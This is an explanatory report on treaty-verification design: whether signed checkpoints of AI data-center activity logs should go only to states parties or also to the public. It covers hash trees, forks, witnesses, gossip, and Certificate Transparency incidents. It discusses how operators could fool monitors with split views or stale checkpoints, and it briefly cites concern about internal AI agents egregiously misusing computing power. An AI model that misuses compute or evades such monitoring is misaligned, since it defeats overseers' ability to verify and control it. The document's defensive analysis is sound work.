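# Public or parties-only access to the checkpoints of AI treaty activity logs

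## What is a log checkpoint, and who could be allowed to see it?

A log checkpoint is a short signed statement that fixes the contents of a much longer record. Internet engineers use checkpoints so that the keeper of a record cannot change old entries unnoticed. A treaty restricting AI research could require data centers to keep an activity log, an append-only record of the AI workloads or agent sessions at a monitored site, and to sign a checkpoint of that log every hour or every day. No such treaty or log exists, but anyone drafting such a treaty would have to decide whether the checkpoints go only to the states bound by it (the states parties) or also to outsiders such as researchers, journalists, companies and states that never joined.

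### A log that grows from four entries to six

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash. The only way to recover a file from its hash is by guessing the file and checking whether the guess gives the same hash.

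A hash tree, or Merkle tree, applies the function repeatedly until a single hash stands for a whole list. Each log entry is one record, for instance that a certain agent session ran for 38 minutes on 64 chips. If a log has four entries, the operator hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. The operator then joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12, and does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34. Hashing h12 and h34 together gives the root of the tree, R4. When two more entries arrive, the operator hashes them to get h5 and h6, hashes those together to get h56, and hashes R4 together with h56 to get a new root, R6.

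```
            R6
         /      \
      R4          \
    /    \         \
  h12     h34     h56
 /  \    /  \    /  \
h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6
```

The new tree contains the old one unchanged. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) give the rule for this shape in *Think Global, Act Local*. The left branch holds the largest power of two smaller than the total number of entries (four, when the total is six), and the right branch holds the rest. Once a branch is full, its root never changes, however long the log becomes.

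A checkpoint of the six-entry log contains the log's name, the number 6 and the root R6, with the operator's signature underneath. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification for internet logs, requires exactly those three lines: name, tree size (the number of entries the checkpoint covers) and root hash. They include no date or time. The specification's sample checkpoint covers 20,852,163 entries in only a few lines. Operators may add further lines, but the specification advises against it because nobody who monitors the log could audit them.

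Two kinds of proof are used with a checkpoint. An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that a given entry is in the log the checkpoint describes. Suppose an inspector has the third entry and the checkpoint for six entries. The operator provides the hashes h4, h12 and h56. The inspector hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with that to get R4, and combines R4 with h56. If the result equals the R6 in the checkpoint, the inspector knows the entry is in the log without having seen the other five.

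A consistency proof is a short list of hashes showing that a later checkpoint only added entries to an earlier one. Going from four entries to six, it consists of one hash, h56. The inspector already has R4 from the old checkpoint, combines it with h56, and compares the result with R6. (One hash is the lucky case, since four entries make a full tree. Going from six entries to eight takes three.)

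Suppose the operator rewrites the third entry after signing the checkpoint for the first four entries. The new text changes h3, which changes h34, which changes the root of those four entries and so the root of all six. To pass the consistency check, the operator would need a hash that, combined with the *old* R4, gives the *new* root. Finding one would mean finding two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible in practice with a good hash function. The operator therefore cannot supply a consistency proof to anyone who kept the old checkpoint and asks for one.

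### Forks, witnesses and monitors

The operator can get around this check, which matters for deciding who gets access. After signing R4, it can show one fifth entry to the inspectors and a different one to everyone else. Both versions extend the same first four entries, so both pass the consistency check against R4. This is called a fork, or split view: two versions of one log, signed by the same key, that cannot both belong to one history. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator can always do this to people who deal only with the operator, by keeping a separate, internally consistent log for each of them.

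The solution is for checkpoint holders to compare their checkpoints. If two checkpoints have the same log name, the same tree size and valid signatures but different roots, the operator has broken the rule against signing inconsistent checkpoints. Anyone with the operator's public key can confirm this from the two checkpoints, without seeing any log entries.

The best-known system of this type is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that let a browser check it has reached the real website and not an impostor. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, describe it as a way for anyone to audit both the companies that issue certificates and the logs themselves. Public access did not remove the problem of forks. A draft of the same standard, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), concedes that a misbehaving log could get around the audits by showing different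 clients different views, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes many of the internet's technical standards.)

Engineers have since added witnesses. A witness is an independent body that countersigns a checkpoint after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. In the usual format, the countersignature also includes the time, which the checkpoint itself lacks. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to establish that a log is append-only, but catching a fork takes several witnesses and a rule that a minimum number must sign a checkpoint before anybody relies on it. Several are needed because an operator could show different versions of the log to different witnesses. Witnesses do not check the content of the entries. In transparency.dev's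 example, a witness to a log of device software could not tell whether the software was legitimate.

Monitors do that job. A monitor is anyone who regularly fetches a log's checkpoints or entries and looks for faults. Under a treaty, a state's inspection agency could act as both witness and monitor. A university group could also act as either, if the treaty gave it access to the material.

### Why a treaty might want such a log

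Two rivals that agree to hold back AI research have good reason to doubt each other. *AI needs trust* (September 2026), from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, argues that a state that cannot verify compliance will assume the worst of the others and cheat in turn. Compliance is harder to verify when AI agents carry out the research themselves, since much of the work happens inside data centers and may need few people. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies at the frontier build robust tools to detect internal AI agents that egregiously misuse computing power. Detecting this misuse requires some record of what the agents did, and a foreign government that wants the same assurance must also be able to trust the record.

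Several verification proposals call for roughly this kind of record. The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favors a halt to the most dangerous AI development, suggests requiring data centers to log their chips' activity for later auditing, and then re-running a fraction of it on hardware both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. In one, security features inside AI chips would make the chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis.

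A hash tree with checkpoints would help such audits because inspections happen after the activity they examine. Suppose an inspector arrives in June and asks to re-run a workload from March. If the operator could edit the March record after hearing which workload the inspector had picked, the test would be worth little. If the operator had signed a checkpoint in March and the inspector had kept it, the operator could not change what the log contained then without being detected. This is an inference from how internet logs work, and nobody has tried it under a treaty.

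Whoever is allowed to see it, a checkpoint only locks in what the operator recorded, whether true or false, and it covers only the machines that feed the log. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the declared uses of large-scale computing and ruling out undeclared ones, such as a hidden data center. An activity log helps with the declared uses, but inspectors would still have to compare it with something the operator does not control, such as power meters or devices that intercept traffic between chips. Those tools are also at an early stage, and Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

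### Proposals and diplomacy in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the proposals had advanced much further than the diplomacy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, had drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. The draft centers on verification because the parties do not trust each other. In July 2026, a statement called Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, it had 1,324 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a trial system on a rack of Nvidia chips to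 check declared work by recomputing it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published by Chinese and Western experts on November 24, 2026, sets out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Governments had agreed on much less than a treaty clause about logs. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though the two sides did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to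 coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and another meeting was planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On November 23, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A day later he told the UN Security Council that effective cooperation meant agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation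 to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### An invented log

There is no real treaty log to study, so this example is invented. A single monitored site adds 1,000 entries an hour to its activity log on an ordinary day, and each entry records one workload or agent session. The operator signs a checkpoint every hour, on the hour. Then something at the site raises the rate to 3,000 entries an hour for five days, after which it returns to normal.

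The log grows by 24,000 entries on an ordinary day and by 72,000 on a day of the surge. Over the five days of the surge, the operator signs 120 checkpoints and the log takes in 360,000 entries instead of the usual 120,000. If the log held exactly one million entries when the surge began, the last checkpoint of the five days has a tree size of 1,360,000. An inclusion proof at that size is still small. It needs at most 21 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte with the common 32-byte hashes.

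These figures are invented, and a real site might log far more or far less. Anyone who subtracts each tree size from the next can see that the number of new entries has tripled, but they can't tell from the tree sizes whether the surge was a banned experiment, a permitted one, or a batch of routine tests before a product launch.

### Who could see what

A treaty could set separate rules for who may see a log's entries, checkpoints and proofs, so asking whether a log should be public can mean three different things. The entries contain the details of the work, and the case for keeping them closed is fairly easy to make. MIRI, which wants the logs, accepts that the content of training runs may be sensitive or secret. The dispute is about the checkpoints and proofs, which contain no readable detail of any workload.

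A treaty could also give people access to the checkpoints without the proofs. Someone with only the checkpoints can still spot two different roots for the same tree size. But given one checkpoint for 1,000,000 entries and another for 1,001,000, that person would need a consistency proof to tell whether the second extends the first or replaces it. The treaty could therefore publish the checkpoints, give the proofs only to witnesses, and ask the public to rely on the witnesses' countersignatures.

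The main levels of access, from the most open to the most closed, are these:

- Everything is public, and anyone can fetch the checkpoints, the proofs and the entries, as with website certificates.
- Checkpoints are public but entries are closed, and the treaty says separately whether the public also gets consistency proofs.
- Only a hash of each checkpoint is public, which commits the operator to that checkpoint without disclosing its tree size or its root.
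- The public gets the checkpoints after a delay, perhaps of months or years, while the states parties get them at once.
- Accredited observers, meaning named outside bodies that accept rules of confidentiality, see the checkpoints and the public does not.
- States parties alone see the checkpoints and the proofs, and outsiders learn only what those states choose to tell them.

A treaty could combine several of these options, for example by sending each checkpoint to accredited observers within an hour and to everyone else a year later.

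## What could outsiders catch that the states parties would miss?

Outsiders who hold only checkpoints and consistency proofs can detect only that an operator has signed two conflicting histories of the same log. The states parties can detect this too, by comparing what each has received. The case for giving outsiders access therefore depends on how often the states would fail to compare, or would compare and not disclose the result.

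### How a fork comes to light

In the earlier example, the operator signs R4 and then writes two different fifth entries. The inspectors get a branch with entry 5a, while everyone else gets a branch with entry 5b and, a little later, a sixth entry, 6b.

```
inspectors:      R4 -- 5a          size 5, root R5a
everyone else:   R4 -- 5b -- 6b    size 5, root R5b; size 6, root R6b
```

Each branch of a forked log looks honest on its own, so neither an inspector nor an outsider would learn more by checking one branch more closely. The fork becomes detectable only when the same person has a checkpoint from each branch.

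If both checkpoints cover five entries, their different root hashes, R5a and R5b, prove that the log is inconsistent. Under the protocols that Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues describe in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, anyone who receives such a pair can stop trusting the log at once.

Proving that the operator showed them different logs is harder if the inspector's checkpoint covers five entries and the outsider's covers six. Roots for different sizes differ in an honest log too, so they have to ask the operator for a consistency proof from five to six. The operator has no valid proof to give, but it can send a bad one, blame the network or not answer. Chuat and colleagues count this only as a warning, which every recipient has to confirm independently with the log. Consistency proofs aren't signed, so a bad one may have come from someone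 else.

An operator who knows this could keep one branch slightly longer than the other, so that no two signed checkpoints ever have the same size. There seem to be two remedies, both inferred from how the tree works. A treaty could require checkpoints at fixed sizes, such as every thousandth entry, so that both branches would eventually have one at the same size. Or someone who holds the entries' hashes on one branch could prove the fork without the operator's help. In the example, that person shows R4, h5b and h6b. Hashing h5b with h6b, and then R4 with the result, gives the signed R6b, so these must be the hashes on the second branch. Hashing R4 with h5b then gives that branch's root at five entries, which differs from the R5a that the operator signed.

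The proof shows that one key signed two histories, but not who used the key. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a standard for logs of statements about software and other goods, notes that nobody can frame a log operator who keeps control of the signing keys. Someone who stole the keys could frame the operator, so a state caught with a forked log might well claim that its keys were stolen.

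A proven fork also does not reveal what the operator was hiding. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used a tool that automatically searches for attacks on a protocol to study what happens when web users pass checkpoints to an honest monitor. The monitor could correctly identify a log that showed different views. Without the hidden certificate, it could not tell whether the company that issued it had done anything wrong, or even whether a bad certificate existed. A dishonest log could raise a false alarm over a harmless certificate. By the same logic, outsiders with treaty checkpoints could prove that a site's operator had forked its log, but they would need the entries, or an inspector who had read them, to learn whether the fork hid banned research.

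### What a public copy adds

Suppose 20 states have joined the treaty and each receives a site's checkpoints. Checking every pair of copies against each other takes 190 comparisons (20 × 19 / 2). With a public copy, each state checks its own copy against the public one, which takes 20 comparisons in total.

This saving matters less than it sounds, because a checkpoint is a few lines of text and a computer can make 190 comparisons in a moment. If every state honestly reported what it received, the states could pass the checkpoint along a chain and make only 19 comparisons. The other 171 protect against a state that lies. More usefully, a public copy lets a state check its checkpoint without asking anyone, and so without revealing that it has doubts.

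All of this assumes that everyone sees the same public copy. An operator that hosts the copy can show one page to visitors from one country and another to everyone else. Sigsum (2021), an open-source project for logging digital signatures, ran into this problem when one of its designers suggested storing checkpoints in further logs. Another objected that this was recursive, since readers would then need to know that they were all seeing the same log of checkpoints. A treaty would have to put the public copy in several places that the operator does not run, such as national archives.

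More outsiders also help if each has an independent chance of comparing its checkpoint with one from the other side of the fork. If that chance is 10%, the fork goes undetected 59% of the time with five outsiders (0.9 to the fifth power) and about 0.5% of the time with fifty. Treitz uses the corresponding formula for detection, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance that Chrome's spot checks catch at least one of n bad certificates when Chrome examines each with probability p.

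The 10% figure is invented, and the formula holds only if the observers' chances of detecting a fork are independent. An operator can remove that independence by giving all fifty outsiders the same branch, so that their checkpoints always match one another. If their only route to the other branch is one contact in an inspection agency, they share a single 10% chance of detecting the fork.

An operator would also be most likely to choose this fork, which shows inspectors one version of the log and the public another. A state party could easily detect it by comparing its own checkpoint with the public one. Outsiders would have nothing to compare until someone on the inspectors' side showed them a checkpoint. In this case, publishing checkpoints helps the states verify the log more than it helps the public monitor the states.

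A fork is more likely to be caught the longer it lasts. No later checkpoint can extend both branches, so the operator has to maintain two logs, and keep the two audiences from comparing checkpoints, for as long as the log exists. If five observers each have an independent 10% chance of detecting the fork every month, the chance that it goes undetected for a year is about 0.2%.

### When the states do not do the checking

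States may have reasons to ignore what they find. Baker and colleagues' framework separates verification from enforcement, as nuclear inspections do. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly refers apparent violations to states, chiefly by reporting to the UN Security Council, and the states decide what to do. A government in the middle of a trade negotiation might do nothing. Treitz describes the equivalent on the web, a monitor that finds a bad certificate and "sleeps on it". Other people can't tell whether the monitor ignored the certificate or never received it. Treitz tests a remedy in which the monitor issues signed receipts for what it has seen. A state's countersignature on a checkpoint would similarly show that the state had received the checkpoint, but not that it had compared it with anyone else's.

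If the operator rewrote the log and showed everyone the new version, public checkpoints would let outsiders detect the change even if a state that had noticed it stayed silent. Outsiders would have the old and new checkpoints and could request the consistency proof themselves. They would still miss a fork if they all saw the same branch and the states that knew of the other branch stayed silent.

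A state can also lose access. Imagine that an inspecting state walks out of the treaty and comes back six months later. Its last checkpoint still fixes everything before it left, but the operator could have composed the entries for the six months at leisure, the night before the inspectors returned. If the operator had published hourly checkpoints throughout, the returning state could demand consistency proofs running through the whole series, and the operator could not have changed any hour's entries after the fact. (Somebody would need to have saved the series, preferably somebody outside the operator's country.)

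The remaining danger is that two governments that both want to break the treaty agree not to examine each other's sites. If they agree at the start, public checkpoints won't stop them, because the operators can leave the banned work out of the logs or describe it as something else. Public checkpoints help if the governments make the deal later, after honest entries have been logged, and want to remove those entries before a new administration, a court or a newly joined state can see them. Copies of the checkpoints held by outsiders would expose the rewriting. This argument is based on how the logs work, and there is no treaty experience to test it against.

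### Forks under a treaty between two states

A fork is much less dangerous with only two parties, because it needs two audiences. If state A hosts the site, state B inspects it, and only B receives checkpoints, A has nobody else to show a second branch to. B can detect any rewriting from its saved checkpoints, so A's best way to cheat is to write a false log from the beginning.

However, other people may see the log even when the public can't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running declared workloads at a data center that both sides trust, whose staff would also see the log. A's own government would see it too if a private company operates the site. The table covers these possibilities.

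| Who gets different histories | Second victim | Who could notice without publication | What public checkpoints add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody, as B is the only recipient | None | B, if A rewrites the log | Almost nothing while B keeps its copies |
| B's inspectors at the site and B's capital | B again | B, by comparing its own records | A third copy |
| B and the center that re-runs workloads | The center | B and the center together | Each can check alone |
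| B and A's government, if a company runs the site | A's government | The two governments together | Each can check alone |
| B and the public | Outsiders | Nobody, since this fork needs a public branch | The possibility of the fork, and a way for B to find it |
| The present governments and later ones, after both agree to a rewrite | Later governments and states that join | Nobody who wants to report it | Old copies that expose the rewrite |

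In most of these rows, B can protect itself by saving its checkpoints and talking to the center and to A's government. In the last row, B has stopped trying to protect itself, and publication does something B could not do alone.

### Who can use an inclusion proof

Publishing inclusion proofs would be of little use to most readers, because checking a proof starts with hashing the log entry, and only someone who has the entry can do that. Under a treaty, that might be the company whose workload the entry describes, an inspector who has examined the record, or a whistleblower.

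Suppose an employee at the site copies the entry for a banned experiment in March, together with its inclusion proof and that day's checkpoint. In June the operator shows inspectors a log without the entry. The employee can publish the three items, and anyone with the operator's public key can confirm that a log signed with that key contained the entry. This works even if the treaty keeps checkpoints secret, because the employee has supplied the checkpoint. Public checkpoints would strengthen the case, because people could see that the operator had released the same checkpoint in March, and the operator could then hardly claim that someone had forged it with a stolen key. An employee who copied only the entry would need help from someone who held the other hashes in the tree.

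Proving that an entry is missing is harder. The log stores entries in chronological order, so the usual way to show that one is absent is to go through all of them. Certificate Transparency gets around this by giving each company that submits a certificate a signed promise that the log will include it, typically within 24 hours. Treitz notes that this promise and a failed inclusion proof together expose a log that left the certificate out.

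A treaty could also ask operators for such promises, but someone other than the operator would have to hold them, which may be difficult. A draft IETF specification (2026) for logs that an operator keeps about its own activity assumes that the party adding entries also signs the checkpoints. An AI company that runs its own data center would then both give and receive the promises.

### What no checkpoint shows

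A checkpoint makes a false entry as hard to alter as a true one, and it reveals nothing about a hidden data center that keeps no log. The IETF standard for supply chains also warns that issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and that entries may not appear in the order the issuers signed them. Under a treaty, an operator could therefore run an experiment in March and log it in June, after deciding how to describe it, and the March checkpoints would still be valid.

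Major web browsers reject a certificate that comes without promises from approved logs, so a company gains nothing by keeping a certificate out of them. A treaty would lack this penalty, because an AI model trained without a log entry works just as well as any other. Chips could in principle enforce logging by blocking unrecorded work, and Baker and colleagues discuss hardware that would stop violations this way, but the protection would then come from the chip, regardless of who saw the checkpoints.

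Inspectors can test an entry by having the workload re-run at the trusted data center, which would ideally report only whether the result matched the declaration. Outsiders can't repeat this test because they don't have the workload, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the information involved could be among a government's most sensitive. Outsiders would still depend on the inspectors to learn whether the log was true, no matter how many of them read the checkpoints.

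### Gossip and witnesses

Observers can also find forks without a public copy through gossip, in which they exchange the checkpoints they have received and look for conflicts. Chuat and colleagues designed this for web browsers, which would attach checkpoints to their ordinary traffic with websites. Each participant needs to keep only the largest checkpoint it has seen, provided it has a consistency proof from the earlier ones, because any conflict with an earlier checkpoint would also show up against the larger one. In a simulation of web traffic from 112 countries, with one user in a thousand taking part, about 74% of participants held a checkpoint from the past day. Chuat and colleagues argue that even a country that cut its citizens off with a firewall would probably be caught once enough people took part and one of them traveled abroad with a device.

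Web users never got this protection at scale. Meiklejohn and colleagues (2020) cite a finding of "next to no deployment in the wild" for gossip of any kind. They suggest this is because the proposals needed big changes to the internet, communication among many participants, or blockchains. States would have an easier time because there are few of them and they already talk to each other.

Gossip finds a fork after people may have relied on it, while witness countersigning is meant to prevent that reliance. The operator sends a witness the new checkpoint, the size of the last one the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the witness verifies the operator's signature, checks the old size against its own records and verifies the proof. If the new checkpoint has the same size as the old one, the roots must match. The witness then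 saves the checkpoint and returns a timestamped countersignature. If the proof fails, the witness must refuse to sign, but it may keep the request as possible evidence of a fork.

Users accept a checkpoint only if it carries enough countersignatures, and the number required depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that if there are 3F + 1 witnesses and at most F of them are dishonest, requiring 2F + 1 countersignatures rules out a fork between users who rely on the same witnesses. In the treaty with 20 states, one hosts the site and the other 19 can act as witnesses, which allows for six dishonest states and requires 13 countersignatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 26 countersignatures from 19 states, so at least seven states would have to sign both. Since at most six are dishonest, at least one of the seven would be honest, and an honest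 witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints.

Under this rule, however, no new checkpoint could take effect if as few as seven states refused to sign or had machines that were down. The calculation is of no use in a two-state treaty, because only one other state can act as a witness.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason to prefer countersigning. An attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can block every attempt to compare checkpoints, but the victim can still verify countersignatures offline. The paper's prototype collected countersignatures from about 8,000 witnesses in roughly two seconds and combined them into one short signature. A treaty would never need that many witnesses, so speed is not a reason to exclude outsiders.

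The choice of witnesses matters more than their number. Niels (2022), writing on Sigsum's mailing list, points out that if a user and a monitor trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log's operator can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. A treaty could easily create this problem by having inspection agencies countersign for the governments and universities countersign for the public. To prevent it, some witnesses would have to serve both the governments and the public. Niels also suggests that a witness stay anonymous until the log has committed to a checkpoint, so that the operator can't choose a branch based on who is asking.

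Independence is hard to achieve. transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians around the world run 15 dedicated witness devices. However, it says one team is behind them all, so the network counts as a single unit of reputation. In the talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda, a maintainer of the Go programming language's cryptography, also describes witnesses as units of reputation and calls a witness network the part of a transparency system "you can't build alone".

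### The monitor who is shown old checkpoints

Countersigning does not prevent every attack that involves no fork. In one that Sigsum describes, the witnesses have countersigned a series of checkpoints from *a* to *f*. When a monitor asks for the latest, the attacker, who controls the monitor's sources, keeps returning *c*, or moves on to *d* only after a long wait. The monitor's checks all succeed because *c* and *d* are genuine. Meanwhile the attacker adds a bad entry under checkpoint *g*, and other people accept it because *g* has its countersignatures. The monitor finds the entry very late or never, and it cannot then prove misconduct by the log or the witnesses because there was none.

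The designers disagreed about the remedy. One wanted witnesses to verify a timestamp on each checkpoint so that a monitor could reject old ones. The other thought monitors should collect checkpoints from many sources, but the first replied that this would be a heavy burden for monitors and easy to get wrong. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still lists the problem as unfinished work.

The attack should be easier to spot under a treaty with hourly checkpoints. If a checkpoint countersigned at 9 a.m. is still the latest one a monitor is offered at 3 p.m., the monitor can tell that six are missing. The operator can't get the old checkpoint countersigned again with a later time, because witnesses refuse any checkpoint smaller than the last one they signed. A public copy outside the operator's control would also help by giving inspectors a second place to look for the latest checkpoint.

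### Is private comparison enough?

A government that wanted to keep checkpoints secret could make a good case that the states parties can detect forks on their own. Web users find forks hard to detect mainly because they have no independent way to talk to each other. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) explain in *Fortress* that if two users of a messaging app compare what they have received by sending messages through the app's own server, a dishonest server can alter those messages. States can compare checkpoints through their embassies, and diplomats can carry a printed copy across a border.

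Even the users of a messaging app may not need a public copy. In the system that Kucherenko and colleagues propose, users sign what the server has sent them and pass it to their contacts through the server. They contact each other directly only when someone resets a key or a check fails. Either all users end up with the same data, or at least one honest user obtains proof that the server cheated, which anyone can verify. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that everyone is online in every round, and on the server not having compromised users too close to one another. A small group of governments could meet those conditions better than messaging users could. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable records of conversations with AI models, takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. A user's devices exchange signed roots over an encrypted channel, and a mismatch reveals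 a fork.

Secrecy would not make the evidence any weaker, either, since a state that found two conflicting checkpoints could publish them that afternoon.

If only the parties could see the checkpoints, outsiders could not tell whether the states were still comparing them. Meiklejohn and colleagues make this complaint about systems that rely on designated auditors, whom users must trust without being able to check that they do the work. A year without any reported fork might mean that 20 governments had compared every checkpoint and found them in order, but it might equally mean that they had stopped comparing, or had found something and settled it among themselves. Parties-only access works only if a party on each side of any fork keeps comparing checkpoints and is willing to report a mismatch, and the treaty might have to last for decades, through many changes of government.

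Most of the benefit comes from having copies that the states parties do not control, and a handful of outside witnesses could hold those confidentially, without full publication. Publishing a hash of each checkpoint might also provide some of the same protection. Meiklejohn and colleagues let users require a countersignature from a particular witness, so a treaty could make a checkpoint invalid unless, for example, two bodies outside any government had signed it. Such a body could catch a late rewrite just as well as the public could. But it would have to be free to report what it found, and the treaty would need to grant that freedom before there was anything embarrassing to report.

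## Do outsiders in fact watch public logs, and do they read them correctly?

A small number of outsiders do watch public logs on the web, and they have been much better at catching faulty logs than at finding bad entries in logs that work correctly. The evidence comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates that is the largest test of open monitoring so far.

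### Finding a bad certificate

Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates. In 2011 hackers broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar of the Netherlands, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that attack prompted the creation of public logs. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have promised to include it. The desktop version of Firefox began doing so in February 2025 (Keeler, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025).

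A log accepts a certificate without checking whether the website's owner ordered it. Somebody has to read the entries to find certificates the owner didn't order, and usually only the owner can recognize them.

In early 2016, Facebook's monitoring tool took less than an hour to flag certificates for several fb.com addresses that its security team had not ordered, according to The Hacker News (2016). Within hours, the team traced them to an outside hosting company. Another Facebook team had authorized that company to get certificates from the issuer Let's Encrypt but had not told the security team. Facebook had the certificates revoked before anyone used them on live servers. The log was accurate and the alert was justified, but nobody had forged anything. An outsider reading the same entries could not have known this, because it depended on what permission a Facebook team had given the hosting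 company.

The case of 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites, went much worse. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for the address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina later said they were internal tests in which someone had entered the wrong address. All 12 were in the public logs, but the first public notice of them was a post on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025, 561 days after the first certificate was issued.

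Cloudflare operates its own logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to such certificates. "We failed three times," Cloudflare wrote. First, its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Second, it filtered alerts too poorly for staff to keep up. Third, because there were so many irrelevant alerts, the company had not switched alerts on for all its own domains. After the forum post, staff misjudged two reports sent through the company's channel for security flaws. Cloudflare first responded 54 hours after the post, when its team noticed a message on a public mailing list. Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report* on September 3 that three of the certificates were still valid.

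Outsiders found certificates that the owner had missed, but they took a year and a half, and 1.1.1.1 is one of the better-known addresses on the internet. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It called the detection lucky because most software that uses this kind of certificate does not require logging, and Fina could have kept them out of the logs.

Many website owners rely on a monitoring service to search the logs. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, asked the five services then active for every valid certificate belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites. They pooled the answers into a list of 382,051 certificates, of which the best service had missed 12.6% and the worst 52.3%. The true shares could be higher, because all five may have missed some certificates.

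These figures date from October 2018, and the services may have improved since. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based systems, repeats the warning that monitors cannot guarantee complete results, so a fraudulent certificate can go unnoticed in a log. Treitz suggests having several monitors check one another.

### Logs that broke their own rules

Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, has reported many of the known faults in the logs themselves. His *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases the log had signed conflicting checkpoints. Only one failure came from a security breach. At least 12 came from two design choices: promising to include certificates faster than the log could add them, and storing the log in an unsuitable database.

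Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, used the same signing key for its live log and a test log. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, showed the danger by submitting a certificate to the test log. He got back a promise that browsers would accept, although the certificate never appeared in the live log, where people would look for it. Izenpe admitted the mistake and said the test log was for internal use. Two days before Izenpe gave that explanation, Ayer argued that the whole system would be worthless if operators could excuse a conflicting checkpoint by saying it came from a different log. Google's Chrome browser dropped the log, although Sleevi (2016), who announced the removal in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, accepted that reuse of the key had caused the conflict.

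On February 28, 2017, an outage at Amazon stopped a log run by the security company Venafi from making backups. When the log restarted that evening, it automatically loaded an old backup and signed a checkpoint for 90,161 entries, leaving out six of the 90,167 covered by a checkpoint it had already signed. Venafi took the log offline about two minutes later, after nine monitors had fetched the bad checkpoint. Ayer (2017) reported the conflict within hours in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*. (STH, short for signed tree head, is the web's older name for a checkpoint.) Google's two monitors missed the bad checkpoint because they checked the log just before those two minutes and not again until just after.

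The certificate authority TrustAsia had a similar accident in November 2020. It had copied its live system for stress tests, and a test machine connected to the live system by mistake. Ayer (2020) reported the conflict the same day in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*. Kurt Roeckx, another observer, looked through the checkpoints he had saved and found two that the log had signed a third of a second apart. One covered 454,600 entries and the other 228,935, a size the log had passed two weeks earlier. The accident affected two of TrustAsia's logs, and Chrome retired both.

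A single wrong bit caused DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log to fail. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes an alert from his monitor at 01:02 UTC on June 30, 2021. The monitor had downloaded 65,569,149 entries and calculated a root that did not match the one in the log's checkpoint. Ayer traced the fault to one entry, whose hash was missing from the tree. He flipped the bits of the correct hash one at a time and found that changing one of them gave a hash that was in the tree. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit before the log signed the checkpoint. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required either a new entry that matched the wrong hash, which is infeasible to find, or a second checkpoint for the same tree size, which would have been a fork.

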